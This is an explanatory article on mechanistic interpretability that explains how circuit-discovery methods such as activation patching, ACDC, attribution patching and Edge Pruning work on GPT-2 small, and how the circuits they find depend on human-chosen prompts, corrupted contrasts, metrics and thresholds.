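# How circuit discovery depends on prompts and contrasts chosen by people

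## What is a circuit, and what does a person supply before the search begins?

Mechanistic interpretability is AI research that tries to explain a trained neural network by breaking its computation into parts. Much of this work concerns circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network's computation that, according to whoever found it, produces a particular behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name. Circuit discovery is the search for such a part. The subject model is the network being studied, here usually a transformer, the kind of network behind current language models. The interpreter is the person or AI system studying it.

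Software now does much of the searching, but it cannot start from the subject model alone. The usual methods also need example prompts, altered prompts to compare them with, and a way to score the output, all of which a person normally chooses.

### The network as a graph

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. It computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities. If the logit of "Mary" is 1 higher than that of "John", then "Mary" is about 2.7 times as probable.

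Most circuit work takes its picture of what happens between a transformer's input and output from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each position in the text then has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its result to. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into logits.

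Because the stream is a running sum, an early component's output is still one of its terms when a much later component reads the stream. Researchers can therefore draw the network as a graph in which any component may connect directly to any later one. The nodes are the components, and an edge is a direct connection from one component's output to a later component. A circuit is a subgraph, a selection of these nodes and edges. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, is still the most common test subject. It has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. The model is tiny by current standards, but *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in its graph.

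### Indirect object identification

The best-studied circuit in a language model comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). It performs indirect object identification (IOI). In this task, a sentence names two people, repeats one of the names, and stops where the other belongs, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct next word is "Mary". Wang and colleagues chose the task because it is linguistically meaningful and because a simple rule solves it, which is to output the name that is not the subject of the last clause.

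To turn the behaviour into data, they wrote 15 sentence templates and filled them from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of common words for places and objects. Every filler is one token long, so that positions line up across sentences. Their main score is the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus that of the repeated one. Over 100,000 examples, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56, or odds of about 35 to 1, and it ranked the correct name above the repeated one in 99.3% of cases. Yet the correct name received only 49% of the probability on average. Much of the rest must have gone to words other than the two names, which the logit difference does not measure.

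The prompts that elicit the behaviour are called clean prompts. Wang and colleagues contrast them with corrupted prompts, a collection they call ABC. These use the same templates but with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". The sentence is still grammatical, but no name occurs twice and there is no longer a single plausible answer.

### Patching one pair of prompts

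The basic experiment is activation patching. An activation is the set of numbers that a component puts out on a given prompt, and patching means overwriting it with the numbers from a different prompt. For one pair and one attention head, the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the subject model on the corrupted prompt and save every component's activation.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and record the logit difference between "Mary" and "John".
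3. Run it on the clean prompt again, overwrite the chosen head's activation with the saved one, let the later layers recompute, and record the logit difference a second time.

If the difference drops, the head was carrying information that helps with the clean prompt and is missing from the corrupted one. The researcher repeats this for every component of interest and averages the results over many prompt pairs.

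Patching can also run in the opposite direction. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, copy clean activations into a run on the corrupted prompt and look for the component that restores the right answer. They scale the result so that 0 stands for the corrupted run and 1 for full recovery. The two directions can give different results, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. Suppose an output needs two heads to work together. Corrupting either head damages the output, but restoring only one does not recover it. If either head is enough on its own, corrupting one has no effect and restoring one recovers the output.

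Patching in either direction detects only the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda give the pair "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that handle which politician it is. It misses components that encode that the answer should be a country, because their activations are much the same in both runs. Heimersheim and Nanda add that a patching result holds for the prompts used and doesn't support claims about the model's behaviour elsewhere.

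The same applies to the IOI circuit. A head that encodes only that a position holds a person's name produces the same output in an ABC sentence, so patching it changes little and it is left out of the circuit, even though the model could hardly do the task without that information. A head that detects the repetition of "John" is included. This difference between clean and corrupted prompts is the contrast, and it determines what information counts as part of the task.

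Patching with another prompt's activation is one form of ablation, which means replacing an activation to remove its information. Researchers also use zeros, or an average over many prompts. An average removes whatever varies across the prompts and keeps whatever is constant. Because every IOI sentence repeats a name, an average over IOI sentences would have kept the information that a name was repeated. Wang and colleagues averaged over ABC sentences instead, which removes that information. Whether "the IOI circuit" includes the detection of a repeated name therefore depended partly on this choice, which another careful researcher might have made differently.

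### How faithful is the circuit?

The circuit that Wang and colleagues arrived at contains 26 attention heads, which they sort into seven classes. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the heads nearest the output copy the remaining name into the prediction. To test such a proposal, a researcher ablates everything outside the circuit and measures how much of the behaviour survives. The share that survives is the faithfulness of the circuit. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark that compares interpretability methods, use what has become a common formula:

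faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the chosen metric, for instance the logit difference. G is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and ∅ is the model with every component ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model on the metric, and 0 means it does no better than the fully ablated model.

On IOI, the full model scores 3.56 and the circuit scores 3.10, which is 0.46 lower. Ablating everything to ABC averages should remove whatever separates "Mary" from "John", so m(∅) should be close to 0. The formula then gives 3.10 / 3.56, or 0.87, which matches the 87% that Wang and colleagues report. Scores can also fall below 0 or exceed 1. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) found a circuit for addition that scored 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on a task about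 which object is in which box. The negative score means that the model did worse on the box task with only the circuit intact than with everything ablated.

A circuit can score highly and still omit part of the mechanism. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the heads that copy the name to the output, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. They also searched for sets of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently. Some sets produced a gap of up to 3.09 between the two logit differences, nearly as large as the original logit difference. So the circuit recovers most of the behaviour under the ablation they chose, but it can behave differently from the model under others.

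### Which step the software takes over

By 2023 several groups had found circuits by hand in roughly the same way. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) describes the procedure in three steps. First, researchers choose a behaviour, build a dataset of prompts that elicits it, and choose a metric. Second, they choose the units of the graph, such as whole attention heads and MLP layers, single neurons, or heads at particular token positions. Third, they patch repeatedly and discard every component and connection that turns out not to matter. In practice they repeat these steps several times with slightly different data or units until they are satisfied with the explanation.

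Their algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), automates the third step. It works backwards from the output and deletes each edge whose removal changes the model's output by less than a set threshold. In a test on sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", where the model should continue with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of some 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. This is good evidence that a program can do the pruning, but the test did not cover the earlier steps, since ACDC received the behaviour, the prompts, the corrupted prompts and the graph ready-made.

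The term "automated circuit discovery" can be confusing. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes its aim as finding circuits "without human input", but that is true of little besides the pruning. *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, lecture notes by Atkinson and Prakash (2024), states more clearly that the algorithm automates the third step. One of the two lecturers thinks ACDC is famous less for its middling results than for the idea that a program could do this work and be graded against known circuits.

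Later work has mostly extended the automation of the same part of the process. *MechRL* (2026) describes a system that learns to remove edges by trial and error. After training on twelve behaviours, it can find circuits for new ones without a fresh search, but someone still has to specify each new behaviour. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) packages thirteen discovery algorithms in one software library. Eleven of them require pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. The other two use only clean prompts, so they still need a task but no contrast. Seth and colleagues call constructing well-formed pairs "the practical bottleneck" and blame it for keeping circuit discovery largely confined to a few standard tasks.

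### The list of human choices

The table sets out what a person decided for IOI before any search could begin, with an alternative for each item.

| Input | Choice for IOI | An alternative in use |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Naming the indirect object | Continuing with a later year |
| Prompts | 15 templates, with lists of names, places and objects | A single template about the length of an event |
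| Correct answer | The name that occurs once | Any of a range of valid years |
| Contrast | Three unrelated names (ABC) | A new name in place of the second "John" only (Hanna and colleagues) |
| Metric | Logit difference between the two names | Change in the whole output distribution (Conmy and colleagues) |
| Units of the graph | Attention heads | Attention heads and MLP layers (Conmy and colleagues) |
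| Token positions | Five hand-picked roles | All positions pooled (Conmy and colleagues) |

Token positions are the least obvious thing a researcher supplies. Some circuits specify both which attention heads matter and where in the sentence they act. To find such a circuit, the researcher must know which positions correspond across sentences. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) note in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that Wang and colleagues picked out five roles by hand, including the second mention of the subject and the end of the prompt. Where sentences vary in length, Haklay and colleagues label stretches of text by role, so that "war" and "Black Plague" both count as the subject. They describe the labelling as tedious and requiring close knowledge of the task, and show that a language model can draft the labels.

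Several of these inputs help define the task as well as tune the search. Mueller and colleagues write that the corrupted input "defines the task to a large extent", and they extend the point to the metric. If the corrupted prompt swaps in a random name, the task becomes choosing the indirect object over a random name rather than simply producing the indirect object. Hanna and colleagues define a task as a set of paired clean and corrupted inputs together with a metric. For Rai and colleagues, a task is "a human-defined concept" that has no formal specification and becomes concrete only through a dataset. On any of these accounts, asking for the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small makes little sense without specifying the prompts, contrast and metric.

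### Structure that does not depend on meaning

Some components of language models work the same way whatever the words mean. The standard example is the induction head, an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. After "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", it raises the score of "ley". It relies on a head in an earlier layer that copies into each position a record of the previous token, and it searches those records for a match. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define induction heads by their behaviour on a random string of tokens that occurs twice. The head must attend to the token that came next the first time and raise that token's logit. A person had to devise this test, although it involves no names or grammar. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports high scores on the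 attention part of the test in all eight small open models it covers, from 0.869 to 0.978, against about 0.011 for a random head. It is less clear how much these heads explain. Olsson and colleagues suggested that they might account for most of a model's ability to learn from its prompt. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared 12 models and found that learning from a few worked examples depends mainly on heads of another type, many of which start out as induction heads during training. The IOI circuit also contains two induction heads, which help mark the position of the repeated name.

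In *Thoughts on Human Models*, the AI safety researchers Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" to mean an AI system's internal representation of people's thinking, behaviour or preferences. They argue for more research on AI systems that work without one.

Wang and colleagues drew on their own understanding of people to write sentences about friends, shops and gifts, but an induction head would work the same way on gibberish. These cases raise two questions. How much of a published circuit reflects the subject model, and how much reflects the prompts and contrast that somebody chose? And could an interpreter with no human model, and so no ready sense of what a name or a gift is, still find the algorithmic structure?

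## How do path patching and edge pruning turn prompts into a circuit?

The most common methods for finding circuits all build on activation patching. They differ in which activations they replace together, and in whether they make each replacement or only estimate its effect.

### Path patching

Patching a single head can show that the head matters, but not by which route. The head may write to the prediction itself, or it may feed a later head that does. Wang and colleagues devised path patching to tell these apart. It measures how one head, the sender, affects one chosen receiver. The receiver can be the final logits or an input to a later head, such as its query, which determines what that head looks for in the text. The procedure for one pair of prompts is:

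1. Run the subject model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and save every head's activation from both runs.
2. Run the clean prompt again. Overwrite the sender's output with its corrupted value and hold every other head at its clean value, while the MLP layers recompute.
3. Record the value that the receiver would have under these conditions.
4. Run the clean prompt one last time, insert the recorded value at the receiver, let everything after it recompute, and measure the logit difference.

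In step 2, corrupted activations enter through a single head. All the other heads stay at their clean values, so the corrupted information can reach the receiver directly or through MLP layers, but not through another head.

For IOI, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. They first made the logits the receiver and found that only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching three of them sharply cut the logit difference, and these heads turned out to copy the remaining name. Patching two others raised it, so those two normally push against the right answer. The researchers then made the queries of the three copying heads the receiver and found four earlier heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. A further round led to heads that detect the repetition. Each measurement averaged over more than 200 pairs of IOI and ABC sentences. Between rounds,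 a person studied the heads' attention patterns and decided what to trace next.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method from one sender and receiver to any set of routes through the network. Take a network with two layers, f₀ and f₁, each of which adds its result to a running sum. Its output on a prompt x, written out in full, is

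f₁(f₀(x₃) + x₂) + f₀(x₁) + x₀

where all four x's are the same prompt. There is one x for each route from input to output. Suppose a researcher believes that the second layer makes no use of what the first layer produces. To test this, they put the corrupted prompt in place of x₃ and leave the clean prompt in the other three places. If the belief is right, the output stays the same.

Real networks rarely pass such a test exactly, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report the proportion explained. To calculate it, they take the average change in output when only the supposedly unimportant routes get the corrupted prompt, divide it by the average change when every route gets it, and subtract the result from 1. They applied this measure to the induction heads of a two-layer model, with randomly chosen web text as the contrast. The simplest textbook account of induction explained 28.2% of the effect.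 Adding routes through other first-layer heads raised that to 48.6%.

### ACDC

ACDC, the algorithm by Conmy and colleagues, turned this backward tracing into a program. Its usual metric is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

KL(G‖H) = Σ p_G(t) · log(p_G(t) / p_H(t))

The sum is over every token t in the vocabulary, G is the full model, and H is the model with some edges removed. The divergence is 0 when G and H make identical predictions and positive otherwise. Unlike a logit difference, it can be computed without a list of correct answers.

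ACDC starts with H equal to the full graph and with saved activations from the corrupted prompts. It visits the nodes from the output back to the input, and at each node it replaces the signal on each incoming edge, one at a time, with its corrupted value. If the average divergence rises by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge by leaving it corrupted. Otherwise it restores the edge. Later tests therefore run on a network that earlier removals have altered, and in one of Conmy and colleagues' experiments the order of the tests affected the result.

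The researcher also chooses the threshold, τ, and nothing in the subject model determines which value is correct. On IOI, with τ at 0.0575, ACDC returned nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. With τ at 0.00398, it kept 443 of 32,923 edges. This larger circuit included heads that make the right answer less likely, which the smaller one had missed, but it also included many heads that the earlier study had not documented.

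In the Greater-Than result, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges. That run used the probability of valid years minus the probability of invalid ones as its metric, rather than KL divergence, and set τ to 0.01585. Conmy and colleagues generally prefer KL because a search that maximises a task score can find a subgraph that does the task better than the full model, which makes it a poor description of the model. However, on a task about completing Python documentation, the task's own metric worked better than KL.

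### Edge attribution patching

ACDC has to run the subject model again for every edge it tests. In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda proposed using gradients to estimate the effects of all the patches at once. The gradient of a metric with respect to an activation gives how fast the metric changes as each number in the activation rises. Backpropagation, also used to train neural networks, computes all these rates in one backward pass. Nanda estimated that, for a 100-token prompt on GPT-2 XL, this would be about 30,000 times faster than patching each head at each position.

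Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the idea to edges and called it edge attribution patching (EAP). It runs the corrupted prompt once and the clean prompt once, with a backward pass on the clean prompt, and gives each edge an attribution score:

score = (corrupted activation − clean activation) · gradient of the metric

The dot means multiplying each number in the first list by its counterpart in the second and summing the products. If patching lowers a number by 2, and the metric rises by 0.5 for each unit of that number, the estimated effect is −1. The formula uses the corrupted activations only in the subtraction. Syed and colleagues average the scores over many prompt pairs, rank the edges by absolute score, and keep the top k.

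EAP's estimates can be poor. On the Python task, they explained only 27% of the variance in the effects of real patching. Yet EAP matched hand-found circuits better than ACDC did on two of three tasks. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), this is because ranking the edges well matters more than getting the size of each effect right. KL divergence doesn't work as a metric for basic EAP because, on the clean prompt, it compares the unpatched model's predictions with themselves. The divergence is therefore at its minimum of 0, where every gradient is also 0.

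Gradients can also mislead with other metrics. The metric may be flat around the clean activation but change a great deal further along the way to the corrupted one. The version by Hanna and colleagues, EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), deals with this by taking the gradient at several blends of the two prompts. Nobody can blend words, so it blends the vectors into which the model converts them:

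score = (corrupted − clean) · (1/m) Σ gradient at blend k, for k = 1 to m

Blend k is k/m clean prompt and the rest corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues found that m = 5 was enough. KL divergence works here because most of the blends are not at its minimum.

On subject–verb agreement, where the model must continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and not "is", EAP's circuits had no faithfulness until they included 1,000 edges. EAP-IG avoided this by giving a high score to the edge from the input into the first MLP layer, which the model needs. But on IOI, with logit difference as the metric, both methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits built from real patching scores soon passed 0.8.

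### Edge Pruning

All the methods so far examine edges one at a time, or nearly so. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, instead treat the choice of edges as a single optimisation problem. They leave the subject model's weights alone and attach to each edge a number z between 0 and 1, called a mask. The signal that the edge delivers is then

z · (clean activation) + (1 − z) · (corrupted activation)

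At z = 1 the edge works normally, at z = 0 it carries only the corrupted signal, and in between it carries a mixture. Strictly, the "clean" term is the sending component's output in the masked run, where some of its own inputs may already be corrupted. Gradient descent adjusts all the masks together to reduce the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the full model's, while a penalty pushes the share of removed edges up towards a target. After training, the program rounds each mask to 0 or 1, for example at a cut-off of 0.5, and the edges at 1 form the circuit.

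Written as a formula, the aim is to find the circuit C that minimises

average of D(full model on x, circuit C on x and x̃), subject to 1 − |C|/|G| ≥ c

over pairs of a clean prompt x and a corrupted prompt x̃. D is the measure of difference, |C| and |G| count the edges in the circuit and in the full model, and c is the minimum share of edges to remove. Bhaskar and colleagues are open about where the pairs come from. The user "curates" them so that they "differ in crucial task features".

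On a version of IOI with many sentence templates, Edge Pruning found circuits that were as faithful as the next-best method's but had 2.65 times fewer edges. It also worked on CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code that has 3.88 million edges, too many for ACDC to test one by one. The circuits it found there for evaluating logical expressions used about 0.04% of the edges and matched the full model's performance. Bhaskar and colleagues found one circuit for prompts that give an instruction and another for prompts that give worked examples, and the two shared 62.7% of the smaller circuit's edges.

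### What researchers use in 2026

EAP-IG is the nearest thing to a standard method. Seth and colleagues recommend it as the default in CircuitKIT, where ten of the thirteen algorithms belong to the EAP family. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that it generally does best among automated methods on the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues. Newer work often changes one step and keeps the rest. For example, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) replaces the gradient calculation in EAP and EAP-IG with RelP, another rule for passing credit backwards. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports on a competition held on the same benchmark, in which combining several methods and filtering out components whose contribution was unstable worked particularly well.

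ACDC is now mainly of historical importance, though CircuitKIT still lists it among its six well-tested algorithms. Researchers still use path patching when they want to trace routes in detail. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it to measure how much information passes between pairs of heads. The study uses synthetic prompt pairs. The two prompts in each pair have the same format and length, and differ only in a fact or rule relevant to the next reasoning step.

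The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that methods that learn a mask usually find smaller circuits than patching or attribution does. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) is a recent example. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that learns which sets of heads to patch together, because scoring heads one at a time can misrank them when a backup takes over. In GPT-2 small's IOI circuit, ordinary patching gave the main name-copying heads a score of 0.14 and their backups 0.74. When the method also held varying sets of later components at their clean values, so that these could not compensate, the scores became 1.16 and 0.60. This corrects the ranking, but the method still takes its replacement values from a second prompt.

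A few methods search for circuits without corrupted prompts. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) criticize patching for tying the circuit to "prompt-design choices". They instead collect gradients over several paraphrases of each prompt and look for the directions that the paraphrases share. But their method still needs a task, a metric and a set of paraphrases, and its evaluation still relies on a contrast, because they test the results by patching in corrupted activations.

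### Why an unchanged signal scores zero

The attribution score is the difference between the corrupted and clean activations, which the contrast determines, multiplied by the gradient, which the metric determines. If either factor is zero, so is the score.

If an edge carries exactly the same signal on both prompts, the difference between its clean and corrupted values is a list of zeros, so its score is zero however large the gradient is. The edge scores zero even if silencing it would wreck the model's performance, because the formula estimates only the effect of changing the clean value to the corrupted one.

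One might suspect that this is a fault of the approximation, which more exact methods would avoid. They do not:

- In path patching, the sender's corrupted output equals its clean output, so the logit difference stays where it was.
- ACDC replaces the signal with an identical one. The divergence rises by 0, which is below any positive τ, and ACDC removes the edge.
- EAP-IG improves the gradient but multiplies it by the same zero difference.
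- In Edge Pruning, z · a + (1 − z) · a equals a for every z. The mask has no effect on the predictions, and the penalty for keeping edges pushes it to 0.

The usual faithfulness test does not reveal the omission either. When a researcher uses the same corrupted prompts to ablate everything outside the circuit, the omitted edge still carries the signal that the clean and corrupted prompts share. The circuit can therefore reach a faithfulness of 1 while relying on an edge it omits.

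Conmy and colleagues ran into this when they tested ACDC on small transformers made with Tracr, which compiles a known program into a network's weights, so the true circuit is known in advance. One program computes, at each position in a list, the share of items so far that are the letter x. The corrupted prompts were other lists from the same dataset, with positions numbered the same way. Components that depended only on position therefore produced the same output in both runs, and ACDC recovered none of them until the researchers also scrambled the position information in the corrupted runs. When they replaced activations with zeros instead, ACDC recovered the whole circuit.

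Researchers often want such omissions. Nanda compares two IOI prompts that differ only in which of the two people is named again, and notes that the comparison reveals nothing about how the model recognises that a name should come next, adding, "This is by design!" Wang and colleagues likewise averaged activations within each sentence template so that grammatical information would survive the ablation. A narrow contrast isolates one step of a computation, and it misleads only if someone takes the resulting circuit to be everything the model needs for the task.

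The metric can also hide a component if the component's signal changes between the prompts but the change doesn't affect the number the researcher measures. Nanda points out that parts of the model that favour "John" and "Mary" equally cancel out of the logit difference.

### What averaging over examples adds

Researchers compute scores over tens, hundreds or thousands of prompt pairs. This makes the scores more reliable, because any single pair has incidental features, such as one name being more common than the other. Nanda reports that in GPT-2 small, a fixed bias raises the logit of "John" by about 1 relative to "Mary", while the total logit difference is about 3. If the dataset also contains each pair with the names' roles reversed, the bias helps the right answer half the time and hurts it otherwise, so it cancels out.

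Adding more prompt pairs will not reveal a component whose signal is the same in both prompts of every pair, because its score is zero for each pair and so is the average. To find such a component, the researcher has to change how the pairs are made.

Averaging can also hide components that a single pair would reveal. If a component's effect is +2 on half of the examples and −2 on the other half, its average effect is zero, or 2 if the program takes absolute values first, as one of the methods that Conmy and colleagues tested does. A component with an effect of 2 on one prompt in twenty and no effect on the rest averages only 0.1 either way, so it may fall below the cut-off even though it is decisive for those prompts. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues similarly warn that averaging their own measure can make a large unexplained effect on a few inputs look like a small error, when the model may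 be handling those inputs by a different mechanism.

The mix of examples is part of what the circuit describes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* distinguishes circuits for a single query from circuits for a task, which is usually represented by a dataset. A task-level circuit contains the parts of the model that matter enough on enough of the dataset's examples. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues define a behaviour by its inputs and outputs on a specific dataset, which makes the dataset "an essential part of the behavior".

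### A worked example

A toy model with two components shows how the contrast and the metric combine. The clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

- Component A adds 3 to the logit of every name whenever a name is due.
- Component B acts only when one of two names has been repeated. It adds 2 to the logit of the other name, here "Mary".

Both add their contributions directly to the logits, so the attribution formula is exact. On the clean prompt, "Mary" receives 3 + 2 = 5 and "John" receives 3.

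On an ABC sentence, which has three different names, the next word should still be a name, so component A behaves as before. Component B adds nothing because no name is repeated. Neither component adds anything on unrelated text, such as a sentence about the weather.

If the metric is the logit of "Mary", its gradient is 1 for anything added to "Mary" and 0 for anything added to "John". With the ABC contrast, A's output does not change, so A scores 0, while B's contribution falls from 2 to 0, so B scores −2. With unrelated text, A's contribution to "Mary" falls from 3 to 0, so A scores −3, and B again scores −2.

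When the metric is the logit difference, "Mary" minus "John", the gradient is 1 for "Mary" and −1 for "John". With unrelated text, A's contribution falls by 3 for both names, so its score is (−3 × 1) + (−3 × −1) = 0. B still scores −2.

| Metric | Contrast | Score of A | Score of B | Circuit found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Mary" | ABC sentence | 0 | −2 | B |
| Logit of "Mary" | Unrelated text | −3 | −2 | A and B |
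| Logit difference | ABC sentence | 0 | −2 | B |
| Logit difference | Unrelated text | 0 | −2 | B |

All four results are correct. A is essential to explaining why the model says "Mary" rather than some ordinary word, but irrelevant to why it says "Mary" rather than "John". But only one of the four combinations finds A. The standard IOI set-up uses ABC sentences and the logit difference, and either choice alone would exclude it.

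With KL divergence, the circuit also depends on the threshold τ. Suppose the toy model's only other possible answer is "them", with a logit of 0. If ACDC patches A with unrelated text, the logits of "Mary", "John" and "them" go from 5, 3 and 0 to 2, 0 and 0. "Mary" remains 7.4 times as probable as "John", but the probability of "them" rises from 0.6% to 10.7%, and the divergence is about 0.09. ACDC would keep A at τ = 0.0575, the value from Conmy and colleagues' IOI run, but discard it at τ = 0.1. Patching B gives a divergence of about 0.34, so ACDC would keep B at both thresholds. With the ABC contrast, the divergence for A is exactly 0, so ACDC would discard A at any positive threshold.

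### What a circuit is a circuit of

A circuit therefore depends on the subject model, task distribution, contrast, metric and tolerance. The tolerance is τ in ACDC, the number of edges kept in EAP, and the required share of removed edges in Edge Pruning. In path patching, it is the researcher's judgement of how large a drop in the logit difference counts.

Bhaskar and colleagues' optimisation problem includes all five items, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues state most of them in every hypothesis. Once a researcher has fixed all five, methods can be compared by how close they come to the best answer, and EAP-IG can be more accurate than EAP by this measure. Fixing all five may still not determine a single subgraph, because a model with backup components can have several circuits that score equally well.

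Under this definition, two studies can report different IOI circuits for GPT-2 small and both be right. In the toy model, for example, the circuit is B for the logit difference under either contrast, but not for the logit of "Mary" measured against unrelated text. Experiments are needed to measure how much real circuits change when these choices change.

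## How much does the circuit change when the prompts or the contrast change?

Changing the prompts or the contrast often changes the circuit a great deal, but so does repeating the search on a different sample of the same kind of prompt. A researcher comparing two circuits therefore needs to know how much they would have differed with the same kind of prompt and the same contrast.

Most studies compare the structure of two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges that appear in both divided by the number that appear in at least one. It is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for circuits that share no edges. To compare function, researchers take a circuit found on one set of prompts and measure its faithfulness on another.

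### One circuit, many scores

The simplest experiment leaves the circuit alone and changes only the test. Miller and colleagues took the IOI circuit as Wang and colleagues had published it and measured its faithfulness again under slightly different conditions. The original score was 87%. Wang and colleagues got it by ablating attention heads at particular token positions and filling in averages over ABC sentences, about seven per template. Each of the following changes moved the score:

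- Ablating edges instead of whole heads raised it substantially.
- Filling in values from a single ABC sentence, instead of an average, lowered it. The effect was statistically clear for heads but not for edges.
- Ignoring token positions lowered it.
- Averaging over more ABC sentences raised it steadily.
- Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave a much higher figure than averaging the logit differences first.

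The first change poses the biggest problem for the original result. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular positions, so ablating edges at those positions tests their proposal most closely. Under that test, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit separated the two names more strongly than the full model does. Miller and colleagues think such scores would have made the original researchers less confident and might have led them to a different set of edges.

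Scores for individual prompts also varied widely around the average. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model's logit difference on those prompts was close to zero. Prompts that name the subject first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John…") scored consistently higher than prompts that name the other person first.

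To determine which score is correct, Miller and colleagues returned to the compiled Tracr program that computes the share of x's in a list, where ACDC had missed the parts that depend only on position. They argue that this program has two correct circuits, one for each type of ablation. The edge that carries the positions is needed under zero ablation but not under resampling, which fills in the signal from another list. Conmy and colleagues had searched by resampling but graded the results against the circuit for zero ablation. Miller and colleagues adapted the other two algorithms in the test to ablate edges, as ACDC already did, and graded all three against the matching circuit. All three then recovered it perfectly, both for this program and for one that reverses a list.

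They conclude that "The task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." On their account, someone who wants the IOI circuit to include the components that determine that a name should come next ought to replace activations with zeros, while someone who takes that step for granted ought to replace them with averages. They also point out that zero is an arbitrary value for an activation, and that setting many activations to zero can push a model into states it never reaches on real text. No two of the seven earlier circuit studies they surveyed used the same ablation method.

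### What the corrupted prompt leaves in place

For multiple-choice questions, the circuit can depend heavily on how the prompt is corrupted. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues corrupts these questions by relabelling the options, for example from (A), (B), (C), (D) to (1), (2), (3), (4). Wu and Barez (2026) argue in *Query Circuits* that circuits found this way consist mainly of edges that match labels, and contain little of the factual recall or reasoning that picks the right option. They report no measurement of this, but how patching works supports their claim. The question and the text of the options are the same in both prompts, so a component that processes only that text scores zero.

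Wu and Barez use a different contrast, keeping the options but replacing the question with "Which is the most possible answer?" For example, when the original question is about type Ia supernovae, the corrupted prompt still lists "This type occurs in binary systems" as option A but no longer mentions supernovae. Patching with this contrast picks out the components that connect the question to the options. Both contrasts are reasonable, and a researcher could describe either result as "the multiple-choice circuit".

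A close contrast can miss parts of a circuit that are active for both prompts, as an example from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* shows. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves few enough connections for a person to trace. In one task, the model must close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it, and examples differ only in whether that mark is single or double. The circuit contains one neuron that is positive for either mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and the second to choose which mark to write.

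If a researcher patched between a single-quote prompt and a double-quote prompt, the second neuron's activation would change sign. The first neuron's activation would be positive in both runs and might hardly change, so the search could miss this neuron, which locates the quotation mark. Gao and colleagues instead replaced each deleted neuron's activation with its average over the model's training data, and their circuit contains both neurons. Using this average still contrasts the prompt with Python code in general, so the search would still miss a component that has the same activation on all Python code.

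The contrast also sets the scale of the faithfulness score, because calculating the score involves dividing by the gap between the full model's results with and without the relevant information. If the gap is small, the score becomes erratic. On one marketing question, Wu and Barez's test model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the corrupted one. A circuit that scored 0.10 therefore had a faithfulness of 2.15, more than double that of a circuit that matched the full model perfectly.

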